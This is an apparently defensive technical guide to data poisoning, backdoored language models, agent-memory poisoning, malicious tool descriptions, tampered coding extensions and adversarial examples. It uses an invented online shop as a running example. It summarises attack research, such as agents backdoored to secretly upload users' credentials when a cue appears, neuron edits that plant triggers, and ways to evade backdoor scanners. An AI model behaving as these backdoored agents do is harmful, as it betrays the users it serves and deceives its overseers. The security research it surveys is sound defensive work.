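The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent, which is nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a modern training collection. To get 250 poisoned documents through, an attacker would have to try posting on between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the rest of the page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. They did not test these remedies, and their estimate is based on a single set of filters.

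A source can also change after somebody has approved it. Carlini and colleagues showed this with image collections that consist only of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the pictures. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can serve any picture from the old address. In 2023, 60 dollars would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of the pictures in either of two collections that each listed hundreds of millions of images.

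A cryptographic hash solves this particular problem. When the maintainer first collects a picture, a program computes its hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the picture. The maintainer publishes the hash with the picture's address. A user who downloads a picture from that address computes its hash and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six collections published hashes, and the team added hash checking as an option in the most popular download tool.

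Checking pictures against their original hashes throws away a lot of good data, because websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate such small changes, would keep more of the pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes. Hashes also only help if people check them. Two older collections had included hashes for years, but for each collection, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

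A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since collection, but the file may have been poisoned before then. For example, Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could have got malicious edits into as many as 6.5 percent of the English articles in a copy, without other safeguards. They propose waiting before releasing the copy and applying trusted editors' corrections in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

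The invented shop can apply both ideas by leaving the latest two months of tickets out of the training set, which allows time for fraud to be discovered, and then hashing the finished set so that it can detect any changes made before training.

### Removing duplicates and outliers

Deduplication, the removal of repeated items, stops an attacker from easily adding many copies of one text, but only if the software compares the right parts of the data. When Graf and colleagues added a step that removed duplicate documents, it caught no additional planted comments, probably because each comment sat on a page that was otherwise unique. The invented shop should therefore compare tickets after removing names and order numbers.

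It can also limit how many tickets any one sender contributes. If the limit is 20, planting 250 tickets takes at least 13 senders. Someone who opens 13 accounts can still plant that many, but the limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad ticket.

Poisoned data is often hard to recognise. An outlier filter scores each item by how much it differs from the rest and discards the most unusual. This works against the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but much less well against a plausible sentence. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tested three kinds of outlier detector and a language model as judge, in several configurations. The cutoff flagged 2 percent of the examples, or about 100. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples, while picking 100 at random would have caught about two.

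Draganov and colleagues report a fine-tuning attack that got past all 11 data-level defences they tried, even when the filtering model had a full description of the attack. The same kinds of filter did stop older, more conspicuous attacks, so filtering still makes an attacker's job harder, but it can't guarantee that the remaining data is clean.

As an alternative to removing poisoned text, some developers have one model rephrase web text before training another on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rephrasing removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the planted claims, since a faithful paraphrase of a false statement preserves the falsehood.

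### Comparing with a model trained on trusted data

If the owner has some data from a source it trusts, it can train a second model on only that data and compare the two models. The invented shop could fine-tune one copy of its language model on 5,000 tickets that staff have checked against the order database, and another on all 50,000. It would then give both copies the same 1,000 test emails and read the cases where their answers differ.

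For a fair comparison, Halder and colleagues paired each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, amount of training text and schedule. The shop cannot match the amount of text, because its trusted set is a tenth the size of the full set. It should therefore also train a third copy on 5,000 tickets drawn at random from the full set, to separate the effect of size from the effect of bad data.

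This can reveal a general loss of quality, or a changed opinion if the test questions touch on the subject. It will usually miss a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the fine-tuned models kept behaving normally without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a phrase that resembled it. So the two copies would answer all 1,000 emails equally well unless one of the emails included the trigger.

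The comparison also assumes that the trusted data is free of poisoned examples. It requires a second training run, which is affordable for 50,000 tickets but expensive for a large language model.

### Training in parts and taking a vote

One method limits the effect of poisoned items without anybody having to find them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed it for classifiers. Suppose the invented shop trains its photo check this way, with 50 models:

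1. A program computes a number h(t) from the contents of each training picture t and its label. The remainder of h(t) divided by 50 decides which of 50 groups the picture joins. Because the number depends on nothing but the picture and its label, adding one picture never moves another to a different group.
2. The shop trains one model on each group. It fixes the order of the pictures and the random starting values, so that the same group always produces the same model.
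3. When a customer sends a photo, all 50 models label it, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed ranking of the labels settles ties.

One planted picture lands in one group, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model moves its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of planted pictures that cannot change the result is therefore

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − b) ÷ 2⌋

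where n₁ is the number of votes for the leader, n₂ the number for the runner-up, and b is 0 if the leader wins a tie and 1 if it loses. The half-brackets mean rounding down. (With more than two labels, the shop calculates this for each rival and takes the smallest result.)

Suppose 38 models label a photo "undamaged", 10 label it "damaged" and 2 label it "unclear". If ties go to "undamaged", r = (38 − 10) ÷ 2 = 14. With 14 planted pictures, the worst outcome is a 24–24 tie, so the verdict stands. If ties go to "damaged", r = (38 − 10 − 1) ÷ 2 = 13.5, which rounds down to 13. The shop can rank the labels so that ties go to the one that doesn't lead to a payout.

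Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different group. The guarantee therefore covers up to 14 planted pictures or 7 altered ones. It holds however the attacker designed the pictures, and the shop does not need to know which ones they are. It ensures only that these pictures did not change the result, so "undamaged" may still be wrong.

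The price is accuracy, since each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard sets of pictures:

| Training pictures | Number of models | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions tolerated for at least half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
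| 50,000 small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photos (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

Digits are so easy that a model can learn something from 20 examples. But on the small photos, going from 50 models to 250 lowered accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. A variant that learns from all the pictures but splits up the labels did far better on those photos, tolerating 392 flipped labels at 89 percent accuracy. However, it assumes that an attacker can change only labels, and in the invented shop customers supply the pictures.

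Nobody seems to have extended such a guarantee to the training of a full-sized language model, largely because splitting the data among many models leaves too little for each. With k models, the method can never tolerate more than k ÷ 2 planted items, even if the vote is unanimous. A developer would therefore need at least 500 models to withstand the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, so each model would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the size the full training set would support.

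Voting is also harder for language models than for classifiers. A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but 500 language models could write 500 different good replies to the same email. The models could vote on one token at a time, but then every model has to run for every token, and the whole reply is only as safe as the token with the closest vote. An attacker who can post on hundreds of thousands of web pages may also exceed any fixed number of poisoned items that the vote can tolerate.

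Splitting up the data makes more sense for a narrow decision, such as whether to pay a refund, refuse it or pass it to staff. The shop could fine-tune 50 copies of its downloaded model on separate groups of tickets and use their most common answer. The guarantee would cover the tickets but not the downloaded weights, because a backdoor in the weights would be in all 50 copies.

### Document stores and agent memory

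If a system looks up stored information, an attacker can mislead it without influencing its training, because a false entry takes effect as soon as a search finds it. Many assistants have a document store that software searches for each request, copying the closest matches into the model's context window. An agent's memory works in much the same way, except that the agent adds to it.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains a line invisible to human readers, which names a certain company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant stores this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. The user never saw the hidden line and has no reason to doubt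 the advice.

Attacks that poison an AI agent's memory have often succeeded in tests. One attack, MINJA, works through ordinary conversation with the agent, without access to the memory. It stored false records in more than 95 percent of attempts and achieved its aim in more than 70 percent. TechRadar adds that a later paper considered these conditions idealised, and that few people have studied how well the attack works in realistic use. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that another attack, which plants a trigger in a document store, succeeded at least 80 percent of the time with less than 0.1 percent of the store poisoned.

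False statements can do harm even if they contain no instructions. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added falsehoods to a standard test of long-term memory. When falsehoods were 1.2 percent of the stored text, the share of correct answers dropped from 85 to 30 percent. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss a false statement like "this customer's parcel arrived broken". The paper objects to judging defences by attack success rate alone, because that rate does not distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one that the attack made useless.

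The most effective control is to restrict who can write to stored memory. The hypothetical shop could stop its assistant from writing free-form notes and have a program fill in fixed fields from the order database, such as the order number, the date and the amount already refunded. A customer can't put a false promise into a field that only the payment system fills. If the assistant needs free-form notes for other things, the shop can store them separately for each customer, so that one customer's text never enters another's conversation.

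*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a check on the origin of each entry before it gained a trusted place in an agent's memory. The check cut the success rate of planted entries from about 79 percent to zero, and the rate stayed at zero for anything from two to fifteen entries. The paper attributes this to the tested attack being able to reach the memory only through that check. Where agents shared memories, the check cut the success rate from over 60 percent to 3 percent.

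Every entry admitted to a training set or stored memory should carry a source label, because a model that judges only the content can mistake a confident lie for the truth. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* proposes scoring the content and the source separately and using the lower score. If a customer's claim scores 0.9 for content and 0.2 for source, it gets 0.2. An average would give it 0.55, and an attacker could raise that by writing more persuasively.

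A label recording where information came from can be lost when the information is summarised. Suppose a customer writes that a member of staff promised a double refund, and the assistant summarises the conversation as "double refund promised". The claim now looks like the shop's own record. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) examined this kind of laundering, which can also happen when a trusted tool repeats an outsider's text or when several planted entries seem to confirm each other. Existing defences let through up to 68 percent of such attacks. A design that ties an entry's authority to its original source, even after summarising, let through none in tests on eight models. Its designers chose the tests themselves, but the principle is simple enough to use in other systems. Software outside the model should store the label, and a summary should take the label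 of its least trusted source.

Papers disagree somewhat on how to use the labels when the agent searches its memory. *Utility Under Attack* tried subtracting points from entries with doubtful sources and found no setting that worked. It suggests reserving a fixed part of the search results for trusted sources, but has not built this. *Forget to Improve* reports success, but the two papers tested different attacks and used different measures, so their results do not directly conflict. For a team that has to decide now, it seems safer to keep doubtful entries out of important decisions altogether than to rely on a lower score to push them down the list.

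Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can influence the system. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the system gives each entry a trust score between 0 and 1 when storing it, then lowers the score as the entry ages until searches ignore it. As a result, a false entry stored yesterday outranks a true one from last year that started with the same score. A fixed expiry date suits the invented shop better. It could delete each note when the return period ends, because the note has little legitimate use after that.

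Forcepoint also recommends checking new entries against old ones. If two conflict, the system holds back the new one until the user confirms it. It also treats anything about payments or bank details as risky, whatever the source. In the example shop, the order database should settle most conflicts automatically, and staff would confirm the rest. If one email in a hundred leads to a note about money, staff would have 20 notes a day to read.

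## Checking models, tools and packages obtained from others

The invented shop can sort through its own tickets and notes, but it never saw the text that the developer of its language model trained on. It takes the downloaded weights on trust, along with adapters, tool connectors and software packages. An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights. It takes few resources to make, so strangers share thousands of them. A tool connector is a program that lets a model use another service, such as a parcel-tracking site. The system also relies on ordinary software packages, often hundreds of them, to load the weights, split text into tokens and connect to the database.

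A bad download can attack the computer that opens it, or it can contain a model that has learned to misbehave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the two because malware scanners and other ordinary security tools can look for malicious code, but a backdoor in the weights is not code. The file check should come first, because a behaviour test is unreliable on a machine that the file has already taken over.

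### Files that can run code

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine that loads the file. Loading a stranger's pickle file therefore amounts to running a stranger's program. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That count leaves out backdoors in the models' weights.

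Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, cannot store instructions for the loading program to run. Each file starts with a header that lists every table of numbers with its name, type, shape and position, and the rest is the numbers. The loading program only has to copy them into memory. The invented shop should require a format of this kind. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the shop can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

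Some models come with Python files, as well as weights, that define an unusual design, and the loading software may give the option of running them. The shop should not run them unless somebody has read the code. It should also read the chat template, a short script that combines the shop's instructions and the customer's email into one text, because anyone who alters the template can add instructions to every conversation.

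### Signatures, pinned versions and component lists

Even a file that holds only numbers may hold the wrong ones. A published hash lets the shop check that its copy matches the developer's, but an intruder who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is harder to forge. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For a model that consists of many files, the developer can sign one list of all their hashes.

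A signature proves where a file came from, but not how the model behaves. A developer who doesn't know that poisoned training documents have put a backdoor in a model will still sign it. Thieves who steal a publishing credential may also obtain valid signatures. Cline's unauthorised release was published with the company's credential, and a publishing system that signs every release would have signed that one too.

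Pinning means recording the exact version of a component, preferably with its hash, and refusing any other. It works only if the software checks the component it receives against that record. In September 2026 the company AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin by its hash but never verified that the code they received matched it. A team can test its set-up by changing one character in a copy of a pinned component and confirming that the installation fails.

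A component list, or software bill of materials, records the name, version, hash and source of everything in the system. For an AI system, it should also cover the base model, any adapters and the training data. The two common standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for these. The list does not prevent attacks, but when someone announces that a version of a package is malicious, an organization can search one file instead of asking every developer what they installed.

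### How Microsoft's scanner finds a hidden cue

A model can come from its real developer in a safe format and still contain a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft for someone who has the model's files but no idea what the cue or the hidden behaviour might be. It relies on their discovery that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

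1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the cue.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring, as biologists do with DNA sequences.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of a few simple questions and scores how the model reacts.
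4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and compares the model's answers with and without them. If any piece changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step, leaving out some corrections, is

L = γA + δH + ζD

where a lower L is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate cue, meaning how strongly the cue influences the way the model processes them. It is low in a backdoored model because the model handles the cue almost separately from the question. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the answer, which drops when the cue forces one particular response. D measures how likely the model still finds its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

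The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five mostly because the cue was not among the recurring strings or the top ten candidates. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a cue. In one of these, the string it found did not resemble the planted cue but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to approximate cues, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the cue triggered the backdoor about half the time.

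These results are good, but they cover a narrow range. All 41 models learned the same sentence with the same cue, so the test is closer to looking for one backdoor in 41 models than to looking for 41 different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still correctly clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. False alarms can be a serious problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a different scanner identified all three backdoored models in a first trial but also labelled all five clean ones suspicious.

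A cue can be a kind of message rather than a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained models to react to any message of a certain kind, such as one that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They tested whether a model with such a broad cue would output its training examples and found only weak evidence that it had memorised them. This tested the idea behind the scanner's first step and did not measure how often the complete scanner would fail, but the later steps can only examine strings that the first one produces. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method focuses on fixed cues and that an attacker who knows about it could adapt.

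### Reading the weights or the activations

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the cue without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one and computes how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for a few clean fine-tuned models and converts each one:

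z = (s − m) ÷ d

Here s is a token's score in the suspect model, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean models. The token with the highest z is the most suspicious. In one example, the correct token had the highest z of 49,152 tokens.

This recovered part of the cue in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then played the attacker and found two ways to defeat the method, which recovered no cue from any of the 16 models in one test or the eight in the other. In the second test, the backdoor worked just as well as before. Weights-only methods also seem to get worse as models grow. Khilar cites an earlier detector that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

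Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, because the harmless prompts don't contain the cue. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how far the activations differ. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary messages about the books stood out from the other test prompts even though they did not set off the backdoor. An auditor could use the top-ranked prompts to guess what to try next.

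When Haselhorst and colleagues trained that model to evade their detector, the strongest version moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 86th out of 518 groups, but the backdoor then worked on only 13 percent of the messages meant to trigger it. This result is more encouraging than Khilar's, but it comes from a single backdoor.

The methods differ in what they require and where they have a record:

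| Method | Needed besides the suspect model | Parameters in tested models | Weak against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and scoring (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Nothing | 270 million to 14 billion | Broad or changing cues |
| Weights only (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | About 360 to 500 million | Attackers who know the method |
| Activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model and a training run for each check | 7 to 9 billion | Arbitrary cues unlike any test prompt |

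The largest open-weight models are many times bigger than any of these, so the results may not carry over to them. Switching off an internal feature that detects a backdoor's cue may also leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with known backdoors and found features that separated prompts with the cue from prompts without it almost perfectly, but some of those features had no control over the response.

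An attacker with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to do this in an agent. Microsoft had not seen criminals use this technique. Scanning for memorised training examples is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, because the attacker supplied none. Comparing the weights with the originals can reveal the edits, since ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly while an implant makes large changes in a few places. This comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the original model.

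### Poisoned models that use tools

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead the user's machine to run an attacker's code. A team that downloads a dataset should therefore record its source and pin its version, as it would for a model. Microsoft's advice on edited weights also suits downloaded checkpoints. According to Pogorelec's summary in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a team should compare each checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after every update. The team should also give the agent few permissions, run its code in isolation, restrict outgoing network traffic and have a person approve high-impact actions.

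These measures are needed even when a model scores well on tests. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work correctly until a cue appeared, and then to add a second tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The agents did this on at least 99.6 percent of requests with the cue, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it to the user. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones trained in the same way.

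The experiment also gives a first estimate of how many poisoned examples a more complicated behaviour needs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, and success became common at about 1,000. One thousand examples is more than the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish, but would be only 2 percent of the invented shop's 50,000 tickets. As in the earlier experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

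Pallakonda and colleagues could catch their agents without knowing the cue. They could raise the randomness of the model's choices and watch for tool calls that nobody had asked for, which requires only the weights. They could also have a separate program check every tool call before it took effect. This program caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. At that rate, if the hypothetical refund assistant made two tool calls per email, the shop would have about 69 false alarms a day. The malicious calls were all copies of one upload command, so the test provides little evidence about how well the program would catch other attacks.

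### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Many tool connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A connector supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The surrounding software copies this list into the context window so that the model can choose a tool. The model therefore reads descriptions written by outsiders and may treat them as instructions.

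In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned that a connector could hide instructions in descriptions that users never see in full. It could also replace a harmless description after the user has approved it, so that the model reads text the user never approved. A malicious description can also affect how the model uses a different, trustworthy connector, because both descriptions are in the same context window.

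Suppose the invented shop approves a parcel-tracking tool whose description asks for a tracking number. Two months later, the supplier changes the description to ask for the customer's home address as well. To catch such changes, the shop can hash the description and the list of inputs on the day of approval. Each time the assistant loads the tool, software outside the model hashes them again and, if the hashes differ, blocks the tool until a member of staff has read the new version. Suppliers rarely reword a description, so this takes staff little time.

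The hash does not cover what the connector does with the data it receives. A connector on the supplier's servers can start copying customer data without any change to its description. For a sensitive task, the shop can run its own pinned copy of the connector. If it can't, it should at least have a fixed program send the supplier only the tracking number.

### A tampered coding extension

On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) lists the affected releases as 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 and quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that the company's official channels were safe. Hall's *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026) and Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded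 extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) both report that the tampered extension set up a lasting back door through SSH, the usual way to log in to a computer remotely.

An editor extension runs with the permissions of the person using the editor, so this one could reach local files and source code immediately. Hall advises organisations that find the extension to bring in incident responders. Uninstalling it may not be enough, because the SSH access was designed to persist. Accounts of who was at risk differ slightly, as Hall found code for macOS, Linux and Windows, while Cursor's notice lists only the Windows and macOS builds.

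Comparing the download with Anthropic's official release would have exposed the change. The model was not the problem, so a backdoor scanner would not have helped. By waiting a week before installing new versions, the invented shop would have avoided both this extension and the unauthorised Cline release, which stayed up for eight hours. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the shop needs a way to install urgent ones sooner, after somebody checks the changes by hand.

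A component list that covered only the refund assistant would have missed this extension, because the assistant would never have used it. But the developer who maintains the assistant might have the payment system's token on the same laptop as the extension. The list should therefore include the tools that developers use, and it should also determine what their agents may install. A week before the Cursor incident, the company Forever Security described an instruction file in a downloads folder that was designed to make OpenAI's Codex agent install a malicious package.

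### Scanning, retraining or restricting the refund assistant

A scan requires no training, so the invented shop may as well run one, but the result needs careful reading. Suppose one download in 1,000 contained a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean models. Then 1,000 scans would produce about 50 false alarms and at most about one true alarm. Microsoft's scanner at least reports the suspected cue, which the shop can test on an isolated copy. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the scanner missed five of 41 backdoors of the kind it handles best, and nobody knows how common the other kinds are.

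Retraining lets the shop avoid relying on anyone between it and the original developer. A shop using a stranger's adapter could discard it, download the base model from its developer, check the signature and fine-tune on its own tickets. This is affordable for 50,000 tickets, but it doesn't remove any backdoor in the base model. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to train models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained them further on entirely clean data to turn them into agents. The largest still ran the attacker's command about 92 percent of the time when the cue appeared. Training a base model from scratch would avoid relying on someone else's, but a shop can't afford that, and it would need clean data for all of the training.

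Restricting what the assistant can do can limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody finds it. The hourly limit on refunds reduces the loss whether the false refunds come from a planted cue, a poisoned ticket or a customer's email. It does not prevent rude or misleading replies, or stop a backdoor that issues too few refunds to reach the limit. The shop should still download from the original developer and run the scan, because both are cheap. But if it can afford only one major piece of engineering, it should choose the restrictions, which still hold if the trusted developer has published a backdoored model and the scan misses it.

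## Making a model harder to mislead with crafted inputs

A crafted input can fool a model even if its training data is clean and it has no backdoor. In the invented shop, a customer can doctor a photo so that the image classifier labels intact goods as damaged, or write an email whose instructions the language model follows. Researchers have worked on the problem of doctored images for longer, and one defence for classifiers has a mathematical guarantee, which the usual ways of training and filtering language models lack.

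### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier takes in a photo as a list of numbers and computes a score for each label from the whole list. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. An attacker who has the model can calculate how each number affects the scores, then shift every number slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label. Each shift is too small to see, but together they can change the label the classifier chooses. The altered photo is called an adversarial example. An attacker who doesn't have the model can often create one using a similar model, because an adversarial example that fools one classifier often fools others.

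Researchers usually cap the size of the change to an input at a value called ε (epsilon). If ε is 8/255, no colour value in an image may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness.

Adversarial training shows the model attacked pictures while it learns. Mathematically, it is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

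Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part looks for the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer part looks for weights that do well even then. In practice, the training program repeats three steps:

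1. It takes a batch of pictures and, for each one, uses the current model to search for a change that raises the loss.
2. It computes the loss on the changed pictures.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss, so the next search has to beat a slightly better model.

If the search takes ten steps per picture, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The search also does not guarantee that the bad change it finds is the worst one.

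The robust model is usually less accurate on honest pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, which tests each model with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The most robust model in each category performed as follows:

| Pictures | Largest change allowed | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
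|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | Total distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Part of the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary model comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest loss and describes it as common in adversarial training.

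Suppose the invented shop receives 200 photos a day and the first row of the table applies to them. On a day without an attack, the best ordinary classifier would misread one photo and the robust one about 13. If somebody attacked all 200, the robust classifier would misread about 50, while an ordinary classifier would typically misread almost all of them. By choosing the robust classifier, the shop would accept about 12 extra errors a day even if nobody ever attacked it.

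Adversarial training has at least survived serious testing, unlike many other defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, from 2020, broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. The developers of those defences had also tried adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. These failures make a guarantee attractive, because a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

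### A guaranteed radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a certified defence, meaning it has a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a stated size. A program makes many copies of a photo, adds different random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and picks the most common label. This is similar to the vote among models that protects against poisoned training pictures, but uses many votes from one model.

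The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ (sigma) for each colour value. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. If an attacker moves the photo by a distance d, the noisy copies move with it, but the old and new clouds of copies still overlap. Because of this overlap, the probability of the winning label cannot fall below

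Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ)

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The label is certain to win as long as this stays above one half. Since Φ(0) is one half, the guarantee holds for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

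A radius of 0.64 is small for a whole photo. In the shop's example photo of 150,528 colour values, an attacker could change about 18 percent of the values by one step out of 255 each before exceeding the radius. Pasting a white square of 10 by 10 pixels onto a black area would produce a distance of 17.3, or 27 times the radius. The guarantee covers faint noise but not a sticker. It also doesn't cover large changes that look natural, such as a different camera angle, evening light or a shadow that resembles a crack. Within the radius, it ensures only that the label stays the same, even if the classifier's original label was wrong.

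The program has to estimate p from the copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.23, but each photo takes 1,000 runs of the classifier. A larger σ would increase the radius for the same p but hide more of the picture, and the noise at σ = 0.5 is already heavy enough to hide a thin scratch.

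### Checking one sensor against another

Both defences assume that the attacker starts with a genuine photo and changes it slightly. A dishonest customer has easier options, such as photographing somebody else's broken vase or having an image generator draw one. Because the picture does show damage, even a perfectly robust classifier would label it as damaged.

The shop can catch this kind of fraud only with evidence the customer doesn't control. For example, it could check the carrier's records for a damaged parcel or have warehouse staff photograph returned goods. Engineers use the same approach in vehicles. A car that misreads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit can compare the reading with a stored map that shows a stop sign at that junction. Radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) can't read signs, but they can reveal an obstacle that the camera missed.

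Suppose the photo check and the check of the carrier's records each pass 5 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of false claims pass both. A second classifier looking at the same photo would add much less, because whatever fools the first will often fool the second. So the designer should ask what an attacker would have to tamper with to make each source misleading. A customer who writes the email and takes the photo controls both, so they count as one source.

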